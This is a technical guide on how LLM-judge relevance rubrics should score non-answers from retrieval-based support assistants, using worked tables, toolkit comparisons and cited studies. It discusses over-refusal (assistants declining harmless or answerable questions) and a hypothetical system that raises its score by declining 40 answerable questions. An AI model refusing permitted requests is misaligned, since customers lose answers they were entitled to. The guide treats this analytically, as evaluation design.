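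The two results are compatible. Weng and colleagues moved a threshold, for instance from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", and deliberately included many ambiguous cases, where a small shift should be enough to change the verdict. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to reverse verdicts on subjects on which models are strongly trained. Judges also differed in how much they responded to new definitions, with GPT-5.2 among the most responsive and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

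Suppose a team adds one sentence to its relevance rubric: "A reply that declines to answer does not address the question." The sentence will probably work for a refusal to answer a question about refunds, because a model has little reason to score such a refusal highly. It is more likely to fail when the assistant has politely declined a dangerous request, because the judge must then give a low score to behaviour it was trained to treat as correct. Naming the score "answers the question" instead of "quality" may help by making it clearer that a low score isn't a criticism.

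The team could easily miss such a failure. A judge that ignores the sentence will still score direct answers high and off-topic answers low, so good agreement with human scorers on those replies is weak evidence that the sentence had any effect. The team can learn more from replies where the judge's own tendency would lead to a different score than the rule requires.

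## Choosing what score a non-answer should get

Rubric designers can give non-answers a high score, give them zero, leave them out of the average, or score them according to whether the question was answerable. There is a reasonable case for each policy, and the choice can change which system scores best.

### Three systems under four policies

Suppose a company tests three support systems on the same 100 questions. Its help pages contain answers to 80 of them and nothing on the other 20.

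| Replies | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question, on-topic answer | 76 | 76 | 40 |
| Answerable question, off-topic answer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Answerable question, non-answer | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Unanswerable question, on-topic answer | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Unanswerable question, off-topic answer | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Unanswerable question, non-answer | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The judge gives 1 to an on-topic answer and 0 to an off-topic one. Under the answerability policy, a non-answer scores 1 if the question was unanswerable and 0 otherwise, and any answer to an unanswerable question scores 0. The averages, as percentages, are:

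| Policy for non-answers | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Zero | 76 | 90 | 40 |
| Exclusion from the average | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Depends on answerability | 96 | 76 | 60 |

Each system comes first under at least one policy. Systems A and B did equally well on the 80 answerable questions, so their scores differ only because of the 20 with no answer in the help pages.

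Two numbers are enough to work out the scores under the high-score, zero and exclusion policies. If a is the answer rate and r is the share of answers that are on topic, then:

exclusion = r

zero = a × r

high = a × r + (1 − a)

For System A, a is 0.80 and r is 76/80, or 0.95, so the three scores are 0.95, 0.76 and 0.96. Calculating the answerability score requires more information, because it depends on which questions the system declined.

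### A high score

Amazon's completeness prompt for Bedrock knowledge bases explicitly applies this policy to replies that report insufficient information. Microsoft's *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.Prompts.cs* has the same effect without stating a rule.

The best argument for giving a non-answer a high score is that it doesn't reward a system for guessing when it lacks the information. It also gives the average a clear meaning, since the average then falls only when the system gives an off-topic answer. System A gave four off-topic answers, System B ten and System C none, which a developer repairing a search component would want to know.

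System C gets 100 even though it declines 40 questions that the help pages answer. A system that declined all 100 questions would get 100 too. A team that cares about off-topic answers can count them and report an off-topic rate of 4%, 10% or 0%. If the team calls the same information "relevance", readers may assume that customers got answers.

### Zero

Langfuse scores every refusal as not relevant, even when refusing was right, so that refusing more often can't raise the metric. Giving every refusal a zero is also easy, because a team can use the same rule for its test set and its live traffic. Ragas also gives a zero when its check flags a reply as noncommittal.

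A zero for relevance doesn't penalize a proper refusal if the team takes it to mean only that the question went unanswered. But the refusal still gets the same score as an off-topic answer. To tell the two apart, Langfuse has its judge return a separate refusal flag with each verdict.

The flag doesn't correct the average, though. Under this policy, System B beats System A by 14 points, all from on-topic answers to questions whose answers weren't in the help pages. A company that chose System B for its higher average would probably get a system that invents refund terms. A score of zero is therefore sound for a single reply and usable for tracking one system over time if the mix of questions stays similar, but it is a poor basis for ranking systems when some of the questions have no answer in the documents.

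Comparing the three systems only on answerable questions would partly fix their ranking, with Systems A and B both scoring 95% and System C scoring 50%. But someone would have to label which questions are answerable, and the comparison would ignore System B's responses to the other 20 customers.

### Two opposite rules in TruLens

TruLens, the open-source toolkit that contains Snowflake's judges, scores "I don't know" in opposite ways for relevance and groundedness. In the rubrics that Snowflake published, "I don't know" and model refusals get the minimum relevance score, 0 out of 3. The groundedness rubric counts an admission of not knowing as "the most overlap" with the documents and gives it the maximum, 3 out of 3.

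Both rules are defensible because the two metrics measure different faults. A non-answer fails on relevance because it doesn't address the customer's question. But a reply that makes no claim about refunds can't contain an unsupported one, and a low groundedness score would group it with replies that contain invented figures.

The defence of the default groundedness rule is weaker for "The help pages don't cover refunds for annual plans", because that sentence makes a claim about the documents and gets full marks even if it is false. The rule also mentions only doubt and not knowing, so the judge has to decide how to score "I'm not able to discuss refunds or other payment matters".

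TruLens could give a bare "I don't know" a groundedness score of either 1 or 0, the top and bottom of the scale it converts scores to, depending on whether a filter removes the sentence first. Before scoring groundedness, TruLens splits the reply into sentences and removes trivial ones, which Snowflake defines as claims that contain no fact. "I don't know" arguably fits that definition, and if no sentences remain, the score is 0.

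Averaging the relevance and groundedness scores would hide most of what they measure. The table shows the scores three replies should get if the judge follows the rubrics and the filter does not remove the non-answer.

| Reply | Relevance | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The help pages don't cover refunds for annual plans." | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The reply about monthly billing, taken from a help page | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
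| Two invented refund periods, one for each plan | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

These replies need different fixes but have the same average score. Keeping the two scores separate identifies the invented answer, but the non-answer and the off-topic answer still have identical pairs of scores, so distinguishing them requires another label.

*Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* shows the prompt for Snowflake's relevance judge before and after software edited it to improve its results on a benchmark. Both versions give refusals a zero, and the edited version adds a warning against classifying relevant responses as irrelevant. After the edit, the judge accepted 65.5% of the true matches between question and answer, up from 60.5%. The benchmark contained no non-answers by design, so the results can't show whether the warning also made the judge more lenient towards refusals.

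A code example in TruLens's documentation could mislead a team that is building its own test set. It lists an expected score of 0.8 for answering "I don't know" to a question about dental floss brands, and 0.4 for answering a question about how many stomachs a cow has with a remark about grazing. No metric is given for these scores, and the example is probably only meant to show the data format. If a team copied the 0.8 into a test of the relevance judge, that score would contradict the rubric.

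### Exclusion from the average

None of the relevance tools described so far drops non-answers from its average, but researchers often leave them out when reporting accuracy. For example, the accuracy figures for the three commercial RAG products covered only the questions each product answered.

The argument for excluding non-answers is that relevance is a property of answers, so a non-answer has no relevance to score. Excluding them avoids giving a high score that wrongly credits the system or a zero that seems to fault it. The average of the remaining scores measures how often the system stays on topic when it does answer, which helps developers find faults in retrieval.

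However, a system can raise this average by declining questions on which it is less likely than average to stay on topic. This can be desirable. If System B declined the 20 unanswerable questions, it would behave exactly like System A, and its score would rise from 90 to 95. But System A could also raise its score from 95 to 100 by declining 40 more questions, as System C does. Of those 40 customers, 36 would lose an on-topic answer and only four would avoid an off-topic one.

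Reporting the answer rate next to the average exposes this. Readers are unlikely to mistake a system with "100% on topic, 40% answered" for the best one. A system with a lower answer rate may still have been right to decline more often, but these two numbers aren't enough to determine whether it was.

Excluding non-answers also requires a rule for when there are no scores left to average. Langfuse's sample code returns no value when it has no relevance scores, while TruLens's groundedness measure returns 0 when it has filtered out every sentence. An empty result is more accurate for a system that declines every question, but a dashboard that skips empty results would then omit the worst system.

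### A score that depends on answerability

Under this policy, a non-answer gets full marks when the system lacked the information and zero when the system had it. This matches what most companies want from a support assistant, and it is the only policy that ranks System A first in the example.

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a test set from IBM Research that applies the policy. It consists of 110 conversations with 842 user messages about Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government web pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation. The scoring works as follows:

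1. The annotators who wrote the questions labelled each one as answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable from the documents. Ten messages were small talk, such as "Thank you", and Katsis and colleagues left them out of the evaluation.
2. For each reply, an LLM judge decides whether it states that information is lacking. The judge, which was over 97% accurate, returns "yes", "no" or "partial".
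3. The software combines the label and the verdict. It keeps the ordinary metric score only when the question was at least partly answerable and the reply attempted at least part of an answer.

| | The reply attempts an answer, in full or in part | The reply only states that it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable or partially answerable question | The metric's own score | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | 0 | 1 |

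Katsis and colleagues call this conditioning and apply it to three metrics. The first is the faithfulness judge from Ragas. The second is the median score of four LLM judges that compare the reply with a reference answer and the passages. The third is an overlap score that combines measures of how closely the reply's wording and meaning match the reference answer and the passages.

The researchers scored replies to 55 unanswerable questions with and without conditioning to check whether it was necessary. Annotators wrote or corrected the reference replies in the table.

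| Source of the replies | Faithfulness, before | Four LLM judges, before | Overlap, before | All three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference replies | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The conditioned scores are the same for all three metrics because an unanswerable question can only earn 0 or 1, so the average is the share of replies the judge classified as statements that the model couldn't answer. GPT-4o's score of 0.20 means the judge classified its replies to about 11 of the 55 questions this way.

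Before conditioning, the faithfulness judge scored the reference replies slightly below the models' replies, although the models mostly answered questions they should have declined. Katsis and colleagues explain that the words people use to say they don't know may not match anything in the passages. The panel of four LLM judges ranked the reference replies first, but gave GPT-4o 0.66 even though about four in five of its replies attempted an answer.

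Conditioning isn't perfect either. The reference replies scored only 0.87, so about seven of them got 0. The judge may have made mistakes, or it may have marked some replies "partial" because they added related information, a mark that scores 0 when the question is unanswerable.

None of the three metrics measures relevance alone. Katsis and colleagues also tried the Ragas relevance metric but didn't adopt it because its correlation with people's preferences was −0.03. They point out that a later question in a conversation, such as "its address?", often makes no sense on its own, so comparing it with questions generated from the reply doesn't work well. The conditioning rule could be used with any metric, including a relevance judge that sees the whole conversation.

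### How many questions should be unanswerable

Under the answerability policy, systems lose points for declining too often or too rarely, but how many they lose depends on the test set. Llama 3.1 70B declined 44% of MTRAG's unanswerable questions, the highest share among the nine models tested, which Katsis and colleagues attribute to its tendency to say "I don't know" too often. Mixtral 8x22B declined none. On answerable questions, the four LLM judges gave Llama 0.69 and GPT-4o 0.81. Overall, GPT-4o scored 0.76 and Llama 0.66.

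Unanswerable questions made up only about 7% of the messages scored, so GPT-4o's weakness there cost it little. If s is the share of unanswerable questions and the rest are fully answerable, the two models would tie when:

0.81 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s = 0.69 × (1 − s) + 0.44 × s

The solution is s = 1/3, so the Llama model would win if more than a third of the questions were unanswerable. A team that uses this policy to choose a system should therefore match the share of unanswerable questions in its test set to the share among its real customers' questions, or report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

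*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same conditioning to a new set of 666 questions. Of these, 28% are unanswerable or only partially answerable, compared with 15% in MTRAG. Most models still did worse on the unanswerable questions, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models frequently said they didn't know.

The newer test set also includes underspecified questions, which are too vague to have one clear meaning. Rosenthal and colleagues exclude these from the three main metrics and instead score whether the reply asks the user for clarification. This exclusion depends on the question, so it applies to every system equally and can't reward a system for declining, as excluding non-answers can.

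### Answers to unanswerable questions

MTRAG's rule also gives 0 to every attempt at an unanswerable question, which is harsh when a system learned the correct answer in training. In the test of three commercial RAG products, all 74 answers to questions the documents didn't cover would get 0, although 45 were correct. The rule is better suited to questions about refund terms, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training, than to general knowledge questions.

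Giving an invented refund period zero for relevance also confuses relevance with groundedness, because the answer does address the customer's question but has no support in the documents. A team can avoid this by making only the scores of non-answers depend on whether the question is answerable, and letting the judge score every answer as usual. In the example, this would raise System B's score from 76 to 90 and leave System A at 96 and System C at 60. The team would then need a groundedness score to catch System B's invented answers.

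### Answerability on live traffic

MTRAG's method needs labelled questions, so it works only on a prepared test set, not on the questions customers are typing today. One substitute is to ask a language model whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. TruLens offers this as a variant of its groundedness measure. When a reply abstains, the model gives it a low score if the question could be answered from the passages and a high score if it couldn't. TruLens' *Feedback Template Reference* lists the templates for this only under groundedness, so the relevance judge still gives every abstention a zero.

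The substitute doesn't mean the same thing as the annotators' label. Suppose a help page covers annual plans but the search misses it, and the assistant reports that the information is missing. The TruLens variant should give this reply a high score because the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. MTRAG's rule gives it 0 because the documents as a whole do contain the answer. A team that relied on the TruLens variant alone would miss failed searches, since it evaluates only how the model used what it received, while MTRAG's rule evaluates the whole system.

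Answerability also covers only cases where information is missing. When a customer asks for something dangerous, the system should decline even though the documents may well contain the answer. For such questions, the label has to record whether the system should answer, which depends on company policy rather than what the documents contain.

### A practical default

For most teams, the best default is to give every non-answer a relevance score of zero and record in a separate field that it was a non-answer. The field matters more than the score, because without it a non-answer scored zero looks the same as an off-topic answer, and one scored high looks the same as a direct answer. The field also lets the team recalculate the average later, with non-answers scored high or excluded, without running the judge again.

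To choose between systems, the team should add answerability labels to a test set and use the scoring policy that depends on them. A few hundred labelled questions are enough to reveal a large difference like the one between Systems A and C, if enough of them are unanswerable. MTRAG had 55 unanswerable questions, so one reply moved a model's score on them by almost two percentage points.

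## Telling refusals, missing-information statements and off-topic answers apart

A team needs to define "non-answer" before it can record which replies are non-answers, and published definitions differ. The same replies can have a refusal rate of 0% under one toolkit's definition and 20% under another's.

### One off-topic reply under three definitions

Under the refusal prompt that AWS publishes for Bedrock, a reply is a refusal if it directly declines to answer, or if it rejects the request with reasons and suggests another topic. An irrelevant reply that doesn't explicitly refuse is not a refusal. Strands Agents uses the same criteria but reverses the score, so every reply that isn't a refusal gets 1.0. Its documentation describes that score as "Response addresses the prompt", which is wrong for an irrelevant reply.

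PyRIT, the toolkit for probing AI systems for safety weaknesses, can produce the opposite result. Microsoft's *6. Refusal Scorer* includes a test in which a guacamole recipe is the reply to a question about how renewable energy works. The judge classifies the recipe as a refusal "by non-sequitur" when it also receives the question, which PyRIT calls the objective, but not when it receives only the recipe, because it then has nothing to compare the recipe with.

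The third definition comes from Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*. They wrote a rubric to measure over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python program?" Their rubric counts a response as a refusal if it changes the subject without addressing the question or says "I don't have information on that".

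The off-topic reply to the question about refunds was "We charge monthly plans on the first of the month. You can change your card under Settings." This reply is not a refusal by AWS's criteria, but it is by PyRIT's if the judge sees the question, and probably by those of Kumarage and colleagues. Their phrase "attempt to change the subject" suggests an evasion, though, and this assistant only summarised the wrong page.

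The table applies the definitions to the two assistants from earlier. Out of 100 replies, Assistant A gave 20 off-topic answers and Assistant B gave 20 missing-information statements, and the rest were direct answers. The rates are predictions from the definitions.

| Definition | Refusal rate, Assistant A | Refusal rate, Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0% | 0% to 20%, depending on whether the judge thinks the reply declines to answer |
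| PyRIT, with the question | 20% | Probably 20% |
| Kumarage and colleagues | 20% | 20% |

Under the last two definitions, the refusal flag can't distinguish the assistant that needs a better search from the one that needs a new help page, which is what it was added to do.

These definitions suit their original purposes. An attack meant to extract bomb-making instructions fails whether the model refuses or supplies an unrelated recipe. Someone measuring over-refusal wants to know whether a harmless question went unanswered. Neither use requires knowing why the model didn't answer, but a team repairing a support assistant needs that information.

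Arize, another toolmaker, defines refusal broadly to include missing-information statements, claims that a question is out of scope, and redirections to other resources. An incorrect answer still counts as an answer. The reply about monthly billing could be classed as either a refusal or an answer, since it "avoided answering" the question but is also a substantive response.

The definition of a refusal can also change between versions of a tool. Microsoft's *pyrit.score.RefusalScorerPaths* describes an earlier default that did not count partial information, redirections, questions or excessive caveats as refusals. A separate strict option did count them, and PyRIT's current default is one of its strict modes. A team should save the refusal prompt with its results, or it may mistake an update to the scorer for a change in its assistant.

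A refusal label also doesn't show whether the refusal was appropriate. AWS describes its metric as evaluating whether a model "appropriately refuses harmful requests", but the prompt only covers whether the reply refuses. Refusing to explain a refund policy and refusing to explain how to build a weapon both score 1. Arize states that its evaluator doesn't assess whether a refusal was appropriate.

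### Blocked outputs and keywords

Refusals are easiest to detect when a content filter blocks the output. The software then receives an error code instead of a reply, and PyRIT records a refusal without calling a judge. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each and reports blocks on 9.5% of the requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Grok 4.20, but on none of those to the Llama and Qwen models. Ordinary customer questions should trigger far fewer blocks, but a team that discards empty replies would miss them all.

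A filter can also block the judge. DataRobot's *safety refusal* benchmark marks such a case as inconclusive instead of giving the tested system a zero. The logs therefore need to show whether the call to the judge or the call to the tested system failed.

Keyword matching looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Dreadnode, which offers a ready-made refusal detector of this kind, argues that rules are faster and more consistent than LLM judges when the developer knows which patterns to look for, but refusal wording changes between models. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. A detector that looked for "I'm sorry" would therefore miss almost all of the newer models' refusals.

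Searching for "can't" and "won't" would work better on the newer models, since about 90% of the refusals in that study negated the request explicitly. But it would also flag "You can't get a refund after 14 days", which is a direct answer.

Keywords are more useful for detecting missing-information statements when the developer controls the wording. Katsis and colleagues instructed the models in MTRAG to say "I do not have specific information" when the documents contained no answer. Software can reliably find that sentence but will miss paraphrases, and it still has to check whether an answer follows.

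### Judges that classify the reply

An LLM judge can handle paraphrases. The table lists three judges whose developers compared them with human labels.

| Judge | What it decides | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsis and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Whether the reply states that information is lacking (yes, partial or no) | Replies to 159 questions by two models, plus the reference replies | Over 97% |
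| Rosenthal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | Whether the reply asks for clarification | 80 replies to underspecified questions | 96.2% |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, GPT-5.5 | Whether the reply does all, part or none of what the user requested | 100 replies to harmful requests | 95% |
| The same judge | The stated reason for not complying | 77 of those replies | 93.5% |
| The same judge | Whether the refusal is explicit or implicit | The same 77 replies | 98.7% |

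These figures are encouraging, but each test leaves out cases that matter for a support assistant. Katsis and colleagues used 159 questions, of which 152 were answerable or partially answerable. If every reply to those 152 had been a plain answer, a judge that always returned "no" would have been at least 95.6% accurate without detecting any missing-information statements.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested their judge only on questions that called for clarification, so the result doesn't show how often it would detect a clarifying question where there was none. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* was given only harmful requests, and fewer than 1% of the refusals in the full study cited a lack of ability or information. The sample used to test that judge was also small, and 95 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 89% to 98%.

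None of the three tests required a judge to tell refusals, missing-information statements and off-topic answers apart. A team that needs a judge to do this has to test the judge on the team's own replies.

Even a small error rate can distort the results when non-answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 replies are non-answers, and the judge mislabels 3% of each group. It flags 97 of the non-answers, but also 57 of the 1,900 answers. The reported non-answer rate is then 7.7% instead of 5%, and more than a third of the flagged replies are answers.

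### Why "not a refusal" doesn't mean "answered"

Microsoft's *8. Scorer Metrics* gives results for what appears to be a PyRIT scorer that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack. The scorer found 94.6% of the successes that people had identified, but people agreed with only 77.8% of the successes it reported. The figures fit a test of 74 replies with ten false successes and two missed ones, or a multiple of those numbers. Some of the false successes were probably replies that neither refused nor helped.

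tairc, in *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, describes the same problem in connection with StrongREJECT, a test of attacks on language models. The StrongREJECT researchers found that simple checks for refusal gave attacks too much credit, because a model can avoid refusal language and still provide little useful information. Their evaluator checks whether the reply refused and, if it didn't, rates how specific and convincing the harmful information is. They compared it with the judgments of five people on 1,361 pairs of requests and replies.

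A relevance judge needs both steps for the same reason. If the first step finds no refusal, the reply could still be about monthly billing.

Using only the graded scale doesn't work well either, as PyRIT's high harmfulness scores for refusals showed. Microsoft recommends one call to detect refusals and a second to rate severity, arguing that language models answer better when given one task at a time. This is plausible, but Microsoft reports no comparison of one call with two.

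A relevance judge can follow the same design. The first call assigns a label, and the second scores relevance only if the reply is some kind of answer. With 80 answers and 20 non-answers, this takes 180 calls. Requesting the label and score together, as Langfuse does, takes only 100 but may let one judgement influence the other. A team can test both versions on a few hundred labelled replies and keep the single-call version if its labels are equally accurate.

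### Refusals without refusal language

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found a gap in judges that look for refusals. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify replies to questions designed to reveal bias, using an adapted version of the over-refusal rubric. One question described a Muslim person and a Jewish person fleeing a crime scene before a bomb exploded, and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models often replied that the context didn't make this clear and explained why, without using a phrase such as "I can't help with that".

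The judge frequently failed to recognise these implicit refusals, though Mushtaq and colleagues don't report how often. For questions about bias and toxicity, they switched to asking the judge whether the reply was biased or toxic, which suited their study but doesn't detect non-answers.

A missing-information statement has much the same form. "The help pages don't cover refunds for annual plans" contains no apology and no "I can't", so a judge looking for refusals could easily miss it. The rubric Mushtaq and colleagues adapted lists "I don't have information on that" as an example, but the example evidently didn't cover replies about what the context made clear. A separate label for missing information, with examples that mention the documents instead of the assistant, should work better.

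However, the judge had some reason to treat the reply about the bomb as an answer, because the test set's correct answer to such questions is that the matter is undetermined. Whether a statement of ignorance is an answer depends on the question. If a customer asks, "Do the help pages cover refunds for annual plans?", the reply "No, they don't" answers the question completely, even though it conveys the same fact as the missing-information statement.

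### Rules for borderline replies

Most borderline cases are easier to label if the judge reads the whole reply and bases the label on what the reply provides. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* gives its judge this rule because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or agree to help and then refuse.

**A response that first refuses but then answers the question** counts as an answer. For example, "I can't advise on payments, but you have 14 days on a monthly plan and 30 on an annual one" gives the customer both time limits. AWS's prompt contains the same rule. A response that opens with "Happy to help with your refund question!" but then says nothing useful is not an answer.

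**A reply that answers part of the question and says what is missing** is a partial answer: "You have 14 days on a monthly plan. The help pages don't cover annual plans." Katsis and colleagues' judge returns "partial" for such replies, and Kumarage and colleagues don't count them as full refusals. In MTRAG, one human-corrected reply to a question about how many films Doctor Strange appears in states that it has no exact count, then names several films.

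Related information alone doesn't make a reply a partial answer. Katsis and colleagues give their judge the example of a reply in which the system says it can't explain how to learn SQL without a course but offers help with NoSQL databases. The correct label is "yes", meaning the reply only states that the system can't answer. Likewise, a missing-information statement followed by "You can change your card under Settings" still isn't a partial answer.

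**A hedged answer** gets the label it would have without the hedge. "I think it's 14 days on a monthly plan and 30 on an annual one" is an answer. "You probably have 14 days on a monthly plan, but I'm not certain about annual plans" is a partial answer because, without the hedge, it gives a figure only for monthly plans.

**A clarifying question** needs its own label if the reply asks for a detail that would help the assistant answer and contains no answer itself. Rosenthal and colleagues tell their judge that "I can't answer because I don't have your location" is not a clarifying question, because it names the missing detail without asking for it. "Is there anything else I can help with?" doesn't count either. If the assistant gives both refund periods and then asks which plan the customer has, the reply is an answer.

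Asking for clarification can still be the wrong response. The customer in the example asked about both kinds of plan, so asking "Which plan are you on?" only delays the answer. The label records that the assistant asked for clarification, and a separate label on the question can record whether clarification was needed.

**A correction of a false premise** is an answer if it resolves the question. If a customer asks how to claim a 60-day refund, "We don't offer a 60-day refund" is an answer. "The help pages don't mention a 60-day refund" is a missing-information statement, because it leaves open whether the refund exists. By this rule, the model that wrongly said *Minecraft*'s copper horse armor doesn't exist gave an answer, and the error has to show up in a correctness or groundedness score.

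**A referral elsewhere** is a non-answer unless the customer asked where to go. "Please contact our billing team" doesn't answer a question about the refund policy. If the reply gives a lack of information as the reason for the referral, it is a missing-information statement. Otherwise, "refusal" is the best label, because the likely cause is an instruction to hand over certain subjects, and the developer would look for it in the same place as the cause of any other refusal. Arize also treats redirections as refusals. A company that hands many customers to human staff may want a separate label for referrals.

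**"No" or "none"** counts as an answer when it is the correct response to the question. The rubric used by Mushtaq and colleagues can get this wrong because it counts a harmless answer to a harmful query as a refusal. When asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, one model said no and warned of electric shock. They describe this reply as a refusal, although it answers the question fully and correctly. The judge has to check what the "no" refers to, because "no" is an answer to "Can I get a refund after 60 days?" but a refusal in response to "Can you tell me the refund policy?"

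### A label set

Six labels cover these cases. The judge gives the first one that fits, so each reply gets only one. Before calling the judge, the software marks any blocked output as "blocked".

| Label | The reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer | Addresses every part of the question | "14 days on a monthly plan and 30 on an annual one." |
| 2. Partial answer | Addresses at least one part, whether or not it mentions the gap | "14 days on a monthly plan." |
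| 3. Clarifying question | Asks for a detail needed to answer | "Which country are you in?" |
| 4. Missing-information statement | States that the information isn't available | "The help pages don't cover refunds for annual plans." |
| 5. Refusal | Declines to answer or refers the customer elsewhere | "I'm not able to discuss refunds or other payment matters." |
| 6. Off-topic answer | Only makes claims about something else | "We charge monthly plans on the first of the month." |

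The order determines which label a mixed reply gets. "I can't discuss refunds, but we charge monthly plans on the first of the month" is a refusal, because the refusal is more informative to the developer than the irrelevant fact. With these labels, Assistant A has 20 off-topic answers and Assistant B has 20 missing-information statements.

The judge needs the question and any earlier messages that the question depends on, but not the documents. Without the documents, it can't tell whether a missing-information statement is true or detect an assistant that hides a refusal by claiming to lack information. Greetings and garbled text fit none of the six labels, so a team that sees many of them should add "other" at the end of the list.

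## Writing the rubric clause by clause

Suppose a rubric has one line: "How related is the response to the question? Score it from 0 to 1." A judge that follows it literally gives a 1 to the direct answer about refunds, the half answer, the refusal and both missing-information statements, because each concerns only refunds. The off-topic reply about monthly billing might get 0.5 because it concerns payments.

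Each fix below adds one clause to the rubric. The scores are predictions based on its wording, and a real judge's scores may differ.

### What the reply has to supply

Replacing "related" with "relevant" wouldn't help much, because people also disagree about what "relevant" means. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), three people scored the relevance of a chatbot's reply about a travel schedule that contained no train timetable. One noted the gap and gave the minimum score, another noted it and gave an average score, and the third gave the maximum without comment. A rubric can prevent some of this by stating what earns credit:

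> Relevance is how far the response supplies what the question asks for.

The customer asked for the refund policy and whether it differs for annual plans. The half answer supplies only part of this, so it falls from 1 to 0.5. The billing reply supplies none of it, but a lenient judge could still give it something for being about payments, and could give the refusal something for being about refunds. The next clause removes that credit:

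> Sharing a subject with the question, or repeating its words, earns nothing.

*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) makes a similar separation for search results. Its judge grades each passage on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, so topicality is only one of four criteria. An on-topic passage is useful in a search engine because it may lead the reader to the answer, but it is much less useful to a customer who has asked a support assistant a direct question.

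### Replies that decline

The missing-information statement could still score above 0. "The help pages don't cover refunds for annual plans" does tell the customer something, and a judge might treat it as a report on the policy. The rubric therefore has to name such replies:

> A response that only declines to answer, or only states that the information is unavailable, supplies nothing and scores 0.

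*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of RAG systems, defines a refusal as a statement that the model can't answer from the context, or an admission that its knowledge is limited. This definition suits a test in which the context never contains the answer. But a support team that copied it might miss ordinary refusals such as "I'm not able to discuss refunds or other payment matters", which fits neither part of the definition well.

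One more sentence deals with judges that reward good behaviour:

> This rule holds even when declining was the right thing to do.

Among the six replies, one correctly says that the help pages lack the information, and without this sentence a judge might raise its score for honesty. The judge can't see the help pages, so it would also raise the score of the reply that falsely says the same thing. The sentence matters more for refusals of dangerous requests, although a judge is also most likely to ignore it in those cases.

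| Rubric so far | Direct answer | Half answer | Off-topic answer | Refusal | Missing-information statement, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How related is the response?" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds "supplies what the question asks for" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Adds "sharing a subject earns nothing" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Names non-answers | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0, or more if the judge rewards honesty |
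| Adds "even when declining was right" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A label before the score

Four of the six replies now score 0, for several different reasons. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of how well models predict a person's behaviour, had the same problem. Its lowest score covered both refusals and predictions that were completely wrong, so finding out how many were refusals took a separate analysis. A label, chosen from the six in the previous section, avoids this:

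> First choose the label that fits the response. Then give the score.

In *RefusalBench*, the judge first classifies the reply as an answer attempt or a particular kind of refusal, then gives answer attempts a quality score and refusals "N/A". *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), which compares RAG methods on scientific questions, has a cruder first step. If the judge decides that a reply makes no genuine attempt to answer, every score becomes 0, so even a clearly worded refusal gets 0 for clarity. Irrelevant replies can fail this step too, which would put the billing reply and the refusal back in the same group.

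The label comes first because a language model writes its output in sequence, and each part depends on what came before. A judge that starts with a number may then choose a label to fit it. This is plausible, but the closest experiments tested explanations, not labels, and their results are mixed.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score replies with and without reasoning first. When the judge had criteria but no reference answer, as a relevance judge does, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.638 with reasoning and 0.641 without. On a second dataset, reasoning made repeated scores more consistent, raising Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) from 0.647 to 0.869. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports better agreement with people when the score came before the explanation,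 an order that also cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10. A short note before the label is therefore a reasonable compromise, but a long essay probably isn't worth paying for.

The score for a non-answer depends on the team's policy. A team that gives non-answers zero can keep the clause above. A team that excludes them from the average needs a different one:

> For a refusal or a missing-information statement, return "not applicable" instead of a score.

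This changes the result for the refusal and both missing-information statements, while the billing reply stays at 0. The software then needs a rule for handling the new value. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an evaluation toolkit whose judges can return "CANNOT_ASSESS" for a criterion. A setting determines whether the software skips the criterion, counts it as zero, gives partial credit or counts it as a failure. However, "CANNOT_ASSESS" is for replies that contain too little information to judge. A refusal contains enough to show that the question went unanswered, so it should have its own value.

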